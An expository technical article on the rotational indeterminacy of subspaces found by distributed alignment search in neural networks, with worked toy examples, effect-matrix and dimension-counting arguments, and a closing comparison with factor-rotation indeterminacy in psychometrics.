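# Rotational indeterminacy in learned subspace explanations of neural networks

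## What does it mean to find a variable in a rotated subspace?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. Some of its methods are meant to explain them as a short algorithm that a person could write down and check, with intermediate variables such as "the first two shapes are the same". It is hard to tell which of the network's numbers correspond to which variable. Often no single number corresponds to a variable, so researchers use gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains networks, to look for a rotation of the network's internal coordinates after which a few of them behave as the variable should.

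Rotational indeterminacy is the existence of different rotations that fit the evidence equally well. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about it since the 1920s in factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved variables. The same concern arises for neural networks when a researcher reports that a model represents some variable along a certain direction. If other directions pass the same test, passing it does not show that the network uses this one. How much this weakens the researcher's claim depends on what exactly is free to vary.

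### States, subspaces and angles

For a given input, a layer of a network computes D numbers (in a language model, D numbers for each position in the text). Each set of D numbers forms a vector h, called the activation state or just the state, which is a point in a space with D axes. D is 2 in the toy network below, 768 in the language model BERT and 4,096 in the larger model Alpaca.

A subspace is a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin of this space. Its rank is its number of dimensions, and a subspace of rank one is a direction. We can describe a subspace of rank k with a matrix P whose columns are k mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the subspace. The k numbers in Pᵀh are the coordinates of h inside the subspace (ᵀ marks the transpose, which turns columns into rows). The vector PPᵀh is the projection of h, the point in the subspace closest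 to h.

An orthogonal matrix R is a square matrix whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by R preserves lengths and angles, so R rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and Rᵀ reverses the transformation.

Two subspaces of rank k are related by k principal angles, which generalize the single angle between two directions. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. An angle of 0 degrees marks a direction that both subspaces share, and if all the angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are orthogonal. Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, so one of their principal angles is 0 and the other is the tilt between them. *Grassmann angles between real or complex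 subspaces* (2019) includes a proof that the principal angles fully determine the relative position of two subspaces, meaning that a rotation or reflection carries one pair of subspaces onto another pair of the same ranks exactly when their principal angles agree.

### Algorithms as causal models

Researchers write the algorithm they compare with the network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

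*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them. Suppose the base input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a second input, the source, the pairs are square–triangle and triangle–triangle, so the first pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but "the first pair matches" is given its value from the source, neither pair counts as matching and the answer changes to "true".

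This operation is an interchange intervention, and it also works on a network, because a network is a set of variables with rules too. We run the network on the base input and replace part of its state with the value that part takes on the source input. This first requires an alignment, which is a hypothesis about which part of the state corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. We can then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and check whether their outputs agree.

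Interchange accuracy (often written IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

interchange accuracy = (base–source pairs on which the two answers agree) / (all base–source pairs tested)

If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. A high score is harder to reach with different inputs, because the network must also respond correctly to mixed internal states that may never arise from any single input. A score of 100% means that the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every swap tested.

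### Distributed alignment search

Earlier work looked for alignments by testing one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it assumes that each variable has neurons to itself. That assumption had little support, since researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron can help represent several concepts and that one concept can be spread over many neurons. A variable represented this way may still occupy its own subspace, but one that isn't aligned with the neuron axes. Rotating the coordinate system aligns that subspace with a few coordinates, which can then be swapped.

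Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer, a position and a rank k. For one variable and one source input, the method then repeats these steps over many pairs:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the two states, h_b and h_s. Carry out the matching interchange on the algorithm and note its answer.
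2. Multiply both states by the current orthogonal matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state by those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate the result back with Rᵀ, put it into the base run and let the rest of the network compute its output.
5. Compare this output with the algorithm's answer, using a loss that grows as the network gives that answer less probability, and adjust R to lower the loss.

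Only R changes. The weights of the network and the rules of the algorithm stay as they are.

Steps 2 to 4 collapse into a single line. Let P be the matrix whose columns are the first k rows of R. Then the new state is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

which is the form that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use. To see why, write E for the diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. Step 3 produces Rh_b + E(Rh_s − Rh_b). Multiplying by Rᵀ gives h_b + RᵀER(h_s − h_b), and RᵀER is just PPᵀ, because E deletes every row of R after the first k. In words: take the difference between the two states, keep only its shadow on the subspace, and add that to the base state. If k equals D the shadow is the whole difference, the new state is h_s, and the operation is whole-state patching, which involves no learning.

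So DAS tests a subspace, even though it looks like a search for a rotation, and the other D − k rows of R don't matter. The implementation of DAS in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore learns only the k vectors that span the subspace.

Geiger and colleagues use an orthogonal matrix to restrict the search to rotation and exclude rescaling. Their concession that any invertible, differentiable map would work in principle, even a non-linear one, is much larger than it sounds.

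### A network that computes AND

The same paper has a toy example small enough to work by hand. The algorithm takes two truth values, copies them into two variables V1 and V2, and outputs "true" if both are true. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false), and two neurons whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

neuron 1 = cos(20°)·x₁ − sin(20°)·x₂

neuron 2 = sin(20°)·x₁ + cos(20°)·x₂

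The output adds the two neurons, with weights (1, 1), and then a bias of −1.8. A positive output means "true".

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network gets all four inputs right. We can test whether it also implements the algorithm by aligning V1 with neuron 1. This alignment fails for base [0, 1] and source [1, 1]. In the algorithm, V1 becomes true and V2 was already true, so the answer is "true". In the network, neuron 1 goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while neuron 2 stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

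It fails because the neurons are the wrong axes. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees gives the coordinates x₁ and x₂. The axis for x₁ is the direction d = (cos 20°, sin 20°), or about (0.94, 0.34) in terms of the neurons. The two states differ by (0.60, 1.28) − (−0.34, 0.94) = (0.94, 0.34), which equals d, so projecting the difference onto d leaves it unchanged. The new state is therefore (0.60, 1.28), the output is 0.08, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The other swaps also give the predicted answers. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the earlier negative verdict was an artefact of an arbitrary choice of axes.

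There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source, and when we swap neuron 1, only the pair above gives the wrong result. The mistaken alignment therefore has an interchange accuracy of 15/16, or 94%. In a network this small, an alignment can score above 90% even when its axis is off by 20 degrees.

### The original results

In their first test, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes, until it made no errors. They then tested whether the network computes the two pairwise comparisons as intermediate steps. DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in the first layer of a 16-neuron network, using eight dimensions for each comparison. A brute-force search over alignments to groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual neurons lowered the accuracy to 73%,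 so the rotation does matter. With only one dimension per comparison, DAS still reached 88%.

In the second task, language inference, the model receives two sentences that differ in one word and must predict whether the first entails the second. "Talking to someone in a taxi" entails "talking to someone in a car", but "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments", because negation reverses the direction of entailment. The algorithm has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for the presence of negation. In layer 9 of a BERT model that solves the task perfectly, at the position used to predict the answer, DAS again reached 100%, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The nearest alignment to individual neurons scored 51%.

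These impressive numbers are the best of three runs from different random starts, measured on the data used to train the rotation. Reporting the best run is reasonable for testing whether a good alignment exists. But the best scores don't show whether the three runs found the same subspace, which is the question here.

A search with this much freedom can still fail. When DAS was run on small networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task, it could not raise interchange accuracy at all. It could do so in random networks with far more neurons than inputs, an early sign that success can be misleading. But the search can fail in large networks too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS, a version that learns the rank along with the rotation, to search for the carry digit in column addition in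 two checkpoints of a language model. The learned subspace took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions in each checkpoint. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one checkpoint and 12.5% in the other.

A high score is therefore informative. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to language models, states the usual interpretation, that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented." Whether a high score supports that conclusion depends on how many other hypotheses would have scored as high.

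### Axes, algorithm, subspace

A hypothesis can differ from the reported one in its axes within the subspace, its algorithm, or the subspace itself. Discussions of "non-uniqueness" tend to conflate these differences, which have very different consequences.

The choice of axes is harmless. Suppose that two researchers find the same subspace but describe it by different perpendicular axes. One has the matrix P. The other has PQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix with k rows and k columns that turns the axes within the subspace. For the second researcher the projection is

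(PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = PQQᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ

since QQᵀ is the identity. The matrix Q has vanished. *Geodesic Interpolation on the Grassmann Manifold* (2026) uses the same fact to represent a subspace by its projection matrix instead of by any particular set of axes. And because an interchange intervention depends on P only through PPᵀ, both researchers produce the same patched state for every base and source, hence the same outputs and the same interchange accuracy. This holds exactly, for any network and any data. With k = 1 all that remains of this freedom is the sign of d.

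No interchange of the whole subspace could distinguish the two descriptions, but they agree on everything the method claims. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely, up to differences that are agreed not to matter. The choice of axes within the subspace is the standard example of such a difference. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) defines a subspace as "identifiable up to rotation" if any other description that yields the same predictions must span the same subspace. The choice of axes matters only if someone interprets a single axis, such as the third column of P, as a concept in its own right, which DAS does not support.

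The choice of algorithm is a more serious problem, because DAS takes the algorithm as given and different algorithms can solve the same task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested four algorithms on Alpaca, using the task of judging whether a price lies between two bounds. All four solve the task perfectly in principle. Two of them, one that checks the lower bound as an intermediate step and one that checks both bounds, matched or exceeded the model's own task accuracy of 85%, while the other two peaked at around 72%. The comparison therefore left two algorithms as candidates. A similar problem affects the language-inference result. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the two words and found that this subspace split almost perfectly (98%) into parts that carry the identity of the words. They concluded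 that the apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" holding two words. The corresponding attempt in the equality network stayed at chance.

Even with the algorithm and rank fixed, the choice of subspace remains. If two subspaces have a nonzero principal angle, their projection matrices differ, so some differences h_s − h_b will lead to different patched states. But the test depends only on the final answer, and different states can produce the same answer. The subspaces that score equally well on a given test form its solution set, and the definition of DAS doesn't guarantee that this set has only one member. In the AND network it has infinitely many. The direction 20 degrees from the axis of neuron 1 recovers x₁ exactly, but every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees also gives the right answer on all 16 swaps.

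## How many subspaces can fit equally well?

The number depends on how we define a good fit. If we require an exact output after every swap, a large family of subspaces usually fits. If we require only the right answer, the family is larger. If we instead search for the subspace that pushes the output furthest towards the right answer, we often find a single direction, but this is weaker evidence for that direction than it may seem.

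*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls the effect of an intervention "not yet a unique localisation", because other locations may fit the same evidence. In a small enough network, we can write down every location that fits.

### A closed curve of perfect directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes one number x, stores it in three hidden units as h = x(1, 0, 1), and outputs y = (0, 2, 1)·h. The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. The matching algorithm has one variable, which holds x. If we run the network on a base input x_b and replace the variable's value with its value from a source input x_s, the output should become x_s.

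Unit 3 seems to be the obvious location for the variable, since it receives x and passes it on. Unit 1 also receives x, but its output weight is zero. This makes it a disconnected direction, one that varies with the input but does not affect later computation. Unit 2 is a dormant direction because it has an output weight of 2 and could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

Now take any unit vector v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) and interchange along it. The two states differ by (x_s − x_b)(1, 0, 1), and the component of this difference along v is (v₁ + v₃)(x_s − x_b). The patch adds that multiple of v to the base state. Each unit of v adds 2v₂ + v₃ to the output, so

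change in y = (v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃)(x_s − x_b)

Call a direction perfect if the output becomes x_s for every pair of inputs. That happens exactly when the two brackets multiply to 1. Here are seven directions, with x_b = 1 and x_s = 5:

| Direction v | v₁ + v₃ | 2v₂ + v₃ | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
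| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (−1, 2, 3)/√14 | 0.53 | 1.87 | (0.43, 1.14, 2.71) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 2.00 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Five of the seven directions give perfect results. Two of those, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2, are orthogonal, so two researchers could each report a perfect result for entirely different directions. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an equal mixture of unit 1 and unit 2, neither of which has any effect when we swap it alone. The patched states also differ, and only (5, 0, 5) is one the network would ever compute by itself.

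There are infinitely many more. Rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so we can write any candidate as (p, t, 1 − p), with first and third entries that sum to 1. (A candidate whose first and third entries sum to 0 has no effect and can't be perfect.) The product of the brackets must then equal the squared length of the vector, 2t + 1 − p = p² + t² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to

(t − 1)² + 2(p − ¼)² = 9/8

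This is the equation of an ellipse, so the perfect directions form a closed curve. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the point p = 0, t = 0, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the point p = 1, t = 1. We can move along the curve from one to the other without causing any error in the output.

Unit 3 looks privileged because of the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues point out that a rotation of the hidden layer can assign the same roles to different directions. With (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the new axes, the state is x(0.71, −1.22, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate now carries the input to the output, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. This is the same layout as before, with (1, 1, 0)/√2 in place of unit 3.

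In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) choose another set of axes, in which the network computes x − x + x and so copies its input in two different ways. They attribute the ambiguity to the "lack of preferred bases in linear algebra". The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether some of these directions should be called illusions.

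### The effect matrix

The effect of a swap in this network is the product of how much the states differ along v and how strongly the output responds to v. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the same is true of any smooth network.

They measure the output by one number z, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. For each pair of inputs, let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the states, and let w be the gradient of z, the vector that lists how fast z changes with each coordinate of the state. They evaluate w halfway between the two states. An interchange along a unit vector d adds (d·Δ)d to the base state. To first order, that is, if we neglect terms with two or more factors of Δ, z changes by (w·d)(d·Δ). Averaging over pairs gives

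mean effect of d = dᵀMd, where M = mean of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

M is the effect matrix. It is symmetric, so it has D perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that M stretches without turning. The amounts of stretching are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. From this formula Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the effect of every possible interchange at the site:

- As d runs over all directions, the mean effect takes every value from λ_D to λ₁ and no others.
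- Whole-state patching has a mean effect equal to the trace of M, the sum of its eigenvalues.
- A subspace of rank k with matrix P has mean effect tr(PᵀMP), which lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.

For the three-unit network, w is (0, 2, 1), and Δ is (1, 0, 1) per unit of change in x. This gives

M = 
| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
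| ½ | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are ½(1 + √10), 0 and ½(1 − √10), or about 2.08, 0 and −1.08. They add up to 1 because replacing the whole state replaces the input and changes the output by exactly x_s − x_b. The analysis is exact because the network is linear.

The trace also explains how a second perfect direction can exist at right angles to the first. The effects of any three perpendicular directions add up to 1. They are 0, 0 and 1 for the three units, and 1, −1 and 1 for the axes that Wu and colleagues use. The direction with effect −1 cancels the effect of the second perfect direction whenever the whole state moves, but the interchange leaves it out.

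The range of equally good directions depends on the angle θ between w, the direction in the state that affects the output, and Δ, the direction in which the input moves the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that when all pairs share the same w up to scale, the largest effect of patching any one direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. Here Δ is a weighted average of the pairs' state differences. When θ is 0, the two effects are equal, and only one direction matches whole-state patching. As θ grows, the matching directions spread out.

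Two of these subspaces can be orthogonal only if θ is at least 70.5 degrees. Together they would span a plane with twice the effect of the whole state. Under a shared w, no subspace of any rank has a larger effect than the best single direction, whose effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, so this factor must be at least 2. In three or more dimensions, an angle of at least 70.5 degrees is also sufficient. The three-unit network barely qualifies, with θ = 71.6 degrees. Larger angles occur in trained language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output on tasks with two possible answers.

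### Counting the alternatives

The curve in the three-unit network is one-dimensional because a direction in three-dimensional space has two degrees of freedom, and requiring an exact output removes one. The same counting method works for networks of any size.

A subspace of rank k in D dimensions has k(D − k) degrees of freedom. The matrix P has kD entries, and its columns must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, which imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions. Rotating the columns within the subspace leaves the subspace unchanged, which removes another k(k − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. This leaves kD − k² = k(D − k), as *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) proves in full. *Consensus optimization on manifolds* (2008) gives the same count and notes that for k = 1 the space of subspaces is the projective space, in which a vector and its negative count as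 one point.

Each independent exact constraint removes one dimension. This table gives the results for D = 768, the width of BERT. The last column assumes 400 independent constraints, one for each pair in a typical training set in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments:

| Rank k | All subspaces | One exact constraint | 400 independent constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 766 | 367 |
| 8 | 6,080 | 6,079 | 5,680 |
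| 64 | 45,056 | 45,055 | 44,656 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 131,071 | 130,672 |
| 384 | 147,456 | 147,455 | 147,056 |

Requiring a particular mean effect imposes only one constraint, however many pairs are averaged. Tanyel and Ayvaz consider training objectives that depend only on the mean effect and are lowest at some target τ. Every direction d with dᵀMd = τ minimizes such an objective. If τ lies strictly between λ_D and λ₁, these directions form a family of D − 2 dimensions, or 766 in BERT. If τ equals λ_D or λ₁, only the corresponding eigenvectors minimize the objective.

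A direction can also match the mean effect of whole-state patching while matching its effects on individual pairs poorly. In one of their examples, whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each of two pairs, while a certain direction has an effect of 2 on one pair and 0 on the other, so both have a mean effect of 1.

Requiring the exact effect on every pair is stricter, but 400 pairs may provide fewer than 400 independent constraints. In the three-unit network, every pair imposes the same constraint, so even a million pairs would leave the curve unchanged. More generally, suppose that all pairs share w and that their differences Δ span r dimensions. If part of w lies outside that span, the directions that match whole-state patching on every pair have D − 1 − r degrees of freedom. Additional pairs narrow this set only if their differences add dimensions to the span, so it doesn't help to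 add sentences of the same form that move the state along the same few directions.

Constraints can also conflict, leaving no solution. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two pairs. In one, the input moves the state along the first axis and the output reads that axis. In the other, both happen along the second axis. Patching the whole state has a mean effect of 1, but patching any single direction has a mean effect of at most ½, so no rank-one subspace fits. At rank two, only the plane through both axes fits, because no other plane reaches the maximum effect of 1. A unique solution is therefore possible under an exact test. It arises in this example because the output reads precisely the directions in which the input moves the state.

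### What extra rank adds

Raising the rank of the search quickly enlarges the solution set, partly for the trivial reason that some of the added directions can be chosen freely. In the three-unit network, a plane fits perfectly if and only if it contains (1, 0, 1), the direction in which the input moves the state, or (0, 2, 1), the direction that the output reads. A plane can rotate around either vector and still contain it, so each vector gives a circle of solutions. The two circles meet at the plane that contains both vectors.

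The planes through (1, 0, 1) illustrate a fact that holds exactly in every network. If a subspace contains all the differences between base and source states, projecting a difference onto it changes nothing, so the interchange produces the same patched state as whole-state patching on every tested pair. If the differences span r dimensions, the rank-k subspaces containing them form a family with (k − r)(D − k) degrees of freedom. With D = 768, k = 256 and differences along a single direction, that is 130,560 degrees of freedom. If whole-state patching gives the right answer on the tested pairs, so does every subspace in this family.

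Most of that freedom comes from the other 255 dimensions, which can be anything because the inputs never move the state along them. Makelov and colleagues make the same observation about mixtures of disconnected and dormant directions. Once one such direction works, adding directions along which the data barely vary gives a working subspace of higher rank. Two subspaces of rank 256 are therefore likely to have some large principal angles between them, even if both contain the one direction that matters.

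The counts would be different for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding the same vector to its state on every input instead of swapping part of the state. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, collect the derivatives of all outputs with respect to the state in a matrix J. To first order, adding v changes the outputs by Jv. If J maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to v doesn't change this first-order effect, so the equivalent steering vectors form a flat set of dimension D minus the rank of J. If we measured only one log odds, the rank would be 1 and the set would have 767 dimensions in BERT.

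Their result for the full set of outputs needs a further premise, that the effective rank of J is often lower than D. A language model has far more possible next tokens than state coordinates, so J could have rank D, and then no free vectors would exist. They take the premise from earlier work on overparameterised networks.

Adding a disconnected component to a direction can change the effect of interchanging along it, but not of steering with it, because in an interchange the subspace also determines how much of the difference between the two activations is transferred. In the three-unit network, steering with (½, 0, 1) has the same effect as steering with (0, 0, 1). Interchanging along (½, 0, 1), scaled to length one, has 1.2 times the effect of interchanging along (0, 0, 1). The solution set for interchanges is curved and bounded, and it depends on the data as well as on the later layers.

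### Accuracy imposes only inequalities

So far the test has required an exact output. Interchange accuracy is a weaker test because it depends only on which side of a threshold the output falls.

The AND network makes the difference visible. In terms of its inputs, its output is 1.28x₁ + 0.60x₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means "true". Let d be the direction at an angle δ from the exact axis for x₁, with positive angles towards the axis for x₂. Swapping along d adds

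(1.28 cos δ + 0.60 sin δ)(cos δ · Δ₁ + sin δ · Δ₂)

to the output, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in the two inputs.

Suppose first that the outputs must match exactly. For pairs that differ only in x₁, the output must change by 1.28 times the difference. This happens only at 0 degrees and at 25 degrees, which is the direction of the output weights. For pairs that differ only in x₂, the output must not change, which rules out 25 degrees and leaves the exact axis, at 0 degrees, as the only solution.

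Now demand only the right answers, as Geiger and colleagues do. Two of the 16 swaps set the limits:

- With base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], the answer must become "true". The output is −1.20 + (1.28 cos δ + 0.60 sin δ) cos δ, which is positive as long as δ is above about −6.2 degrees.
- With base [1, 1] and source [1, 0], the answer must stay "true". The output is 0.08 − (1.28 cos δ + 0.60 sin δ) sin δ, which is positive as long as δ is below about 3.5 degrees.

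The other swaps are less restrictive in this range, so these two alone determine the interval of directions that score 100%. That interval covers about 5% of all directions in the plane, even though the network has almost no slack and gets the input [1, 1] right by a margin of only 0.08.

More subspaces fit equally well when the test is less demanding. Suppose that the three-unit network receives only the inputs −1 and +1 and that we record only the sign of its output. A swap then succeeds whenever the product (v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) exceeds ½. We integrated over the sphere and found that about 39% of all directions satisfy this condition and so get a perfect score.

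The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If a subspace gives the right answer on every tested pair, and no output sits exactly on the threshold, then a small enough tilt in any direction keeps all the answers right. So the solution set has the full k(D − k) dimensions. More pairs can shrink the set, but no finite number of pairs can lower its dimension. The subspace of rank 256 that scored 100% in BERT can be tilted slightly in any of 131,072 independent directions and still score 100% on the same data.

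The dimension count shows that a perfect score never singles out one subspace exactly, but it doesn't tell us how large the tolerance is. A full-dimensional region extends in every direction but can still be tiny, so the tolerance could be 30 degrees or a thousandth of a degree. How far the alternatives spread depends on the margins and on the variety of the pairs.

When there are very few training pairs, the directions that fit equally well can differ very widely. Makelov and colleagues trained some of their directions on one pair of facts each, so that a swap would replace the answer for one fact with the answer for the other. Wu and colleagues object to this design and suspect that many directions could reach a seemingly perfect score. Counting the constraints supports their suspicion, because a single swap imposes only one inequality on a direction with hundreds or thousands of degrees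 of freedom.

### Uniqueness supplied by the objective

A search can return the same subspace more than once even when many fit the test equally well, because one of them may score better on the training objective for reasons unrelated to the test.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that an objective that always rewards a larger mean effect selects, to first order, the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is unique up to sign unless two eigenvalues tie for largest. When all pairs share w, no tie is possible because M has at most one positive eigenvalue. Without a tie, every search run that reaches the optimum ends at the same direction, whatever its random start.

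In the three-unit network, that direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between the direction the output reads and the direction in which the input moves the state. It lies about 45 degrees from both (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2. It is not on the curve of perfect directions because its effect is 2.08 times the correct size, so a swap from x_b = 1 to x_s = 5 produces an output of 9.3 instead of 5. If we score only the sign of the output, it still gets 100%. A researcher who repeated the search ten times would find the same direction each time, with perfect interchange accuracy, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network stores x only there.

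The selected direction can be unique even when patching the whole state has no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which the input moves the state along the first axis, Δ = (1, 0), and the output reads both axes equally, w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching only the first axis, where the variable lies. Patching along the top eigenvector, 22.5 degrees from that axis, has an effect of 1.21. If the gradient is instead w = (0, 1), the output ignores everything the input does at this site, so patching the whole state has no effect. The top eigenvector is still unique, and patching along it has an effect of ½. A single pair always has a unique top eigenvector with a positive effect unless Δ or w is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions.

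Minimizing cross-entropy, the loss that DAS normally uses, is similar to maximizing the mean effect, though not identical. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the source's answer, until that confidence is near certainty. But it falls little when the probability of the base's answer drops from an already small value, so the learned direction may not reach the maximum mean effect. An objective that aims at a target effect avoids the overshoot, but if it depends on the mean effect alone, it brings back the D − 2 dimensions of equally good directions, and the learned direction is no longer reproducible.

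Above rank one, even rewarding a larger effect may not determine a unique subspace. With a shared w, the largest possible effect is the same at every rank below D. Tanyel and Ayvaz construct subspaces that reach it by taking the top eigenvector and adding perpendicular directions that do not affect the output. Every optimal subspace contains the top eigenvector, and the remaining k − 1 directions can be any that are orthogonal to both w and Δ. This leaves (k − 1)(D − k − 1) degrees of freedom, or 5,313 for k = 8 in BERT. Repeated searches would agree on one direction but could disagree on the other seven. If M has several positive eigenvalues, as it can in tasks with many possible answers, the k largest determine a unique subspace if the k-th is larger than the next.

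### Limits of the first-order account

The effect matrix describes a network exactly only if the output is linear in the state. Otherwise it leaves out curvature. For whole-state patching the main error cancels, because Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient at the midpoint between the two states, and what remains is of third order in Δ. For a single direction there is no such general cancellation, so the quantities that matter most here, the effects of individual directions, carry a second-order error. (At the last state before the output, this error also averages out if the test set contains every pair in both orders.)

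How much this matters depends on the site. At the last state before the output, the trace of M differed from the exact effect of patching the whole state by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final scores with a non-linear function. In 47 of its 71 tasks, some direction had a larger effect than λ₁, which should be the maximum. When the compression was removed, no direction exceeded λ₁ in any task.

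The first-order approximation is much less accurate inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. At 4,894 of them, at least one of three trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing later layers' attention to the patched position. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved their theorems with the proof checker Lean, so the algebra is not in doubt. But the theorems are about first-order effects and don't establish how well those effects approximate a deep network. In the middle layers, the eigenvalues of M are a useful guide, but trained directions can exceed the maximum they predict.

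The dimension counts rely on weaker assumptions than the eigenvalues do. Suppose that in some non-linear network one direction has a mean effect above the target and another has a mean effect below it. If the effect varies continuously, every path between the two directions must cross the target somewhere. The solutions therefore separate the two directions, and a set that separates two points in this space of D − 1 dimensions must have at least D − 2 dimensions. The argument about accuracy also needs only continuity, and the argument about subspaces that contain all the differences does not need even that. Without the first-order account, repeated searches are needed to find the shape of the solution set and the angles between its members.

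## How did factor analysis deal with the choice of rotation?

Psychologists faced the problem of having many equally good solutions long before anyone searched a neural network for a subspace, and in their case the equivalence is algebraically exact. They gave people sets of mental tests, found that people who scored high on one test tended to score high on the others, and tried to explain the correlations by a few underlying abilities. The correlations could show how many abilities the explanation needed, but not which ones.

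### The factor model

Let x be the list of one person's scores on p tests, each measured from the group average. The model is

x = Λf + ε

The vector f holds the person's values on m factors, the unobserved variables that supposedly lie behind the scores. Λ is a table of loadings with p rows and m columns, in which λᵢⱼ is the weight of factor j in test i. The vector ε collects whatever is peculiar to each test, including measurement error, and its entries are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the model predicts that the scores have the covariance matrix

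ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is diagonal and lists the specific variances, the part of each test's variance that the factors don't explain.

Now take any orthogonal matrix T with m rows and columns, and replace Λ by ΛT and f by Tᵀf. The product (ΛT)(Tᵀf) is still Λf. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, because TᵀT is the identity, and the predicted covariances are

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

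T cancels, just as Q did when we changed the axes inside a DAS subspace. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, call this a "fundamental indeterminacy" of the model. They say it holds if the factors are normally distributed or if the analyst looks only at variances and covariances, a condition that later turned out to matter a great deal.

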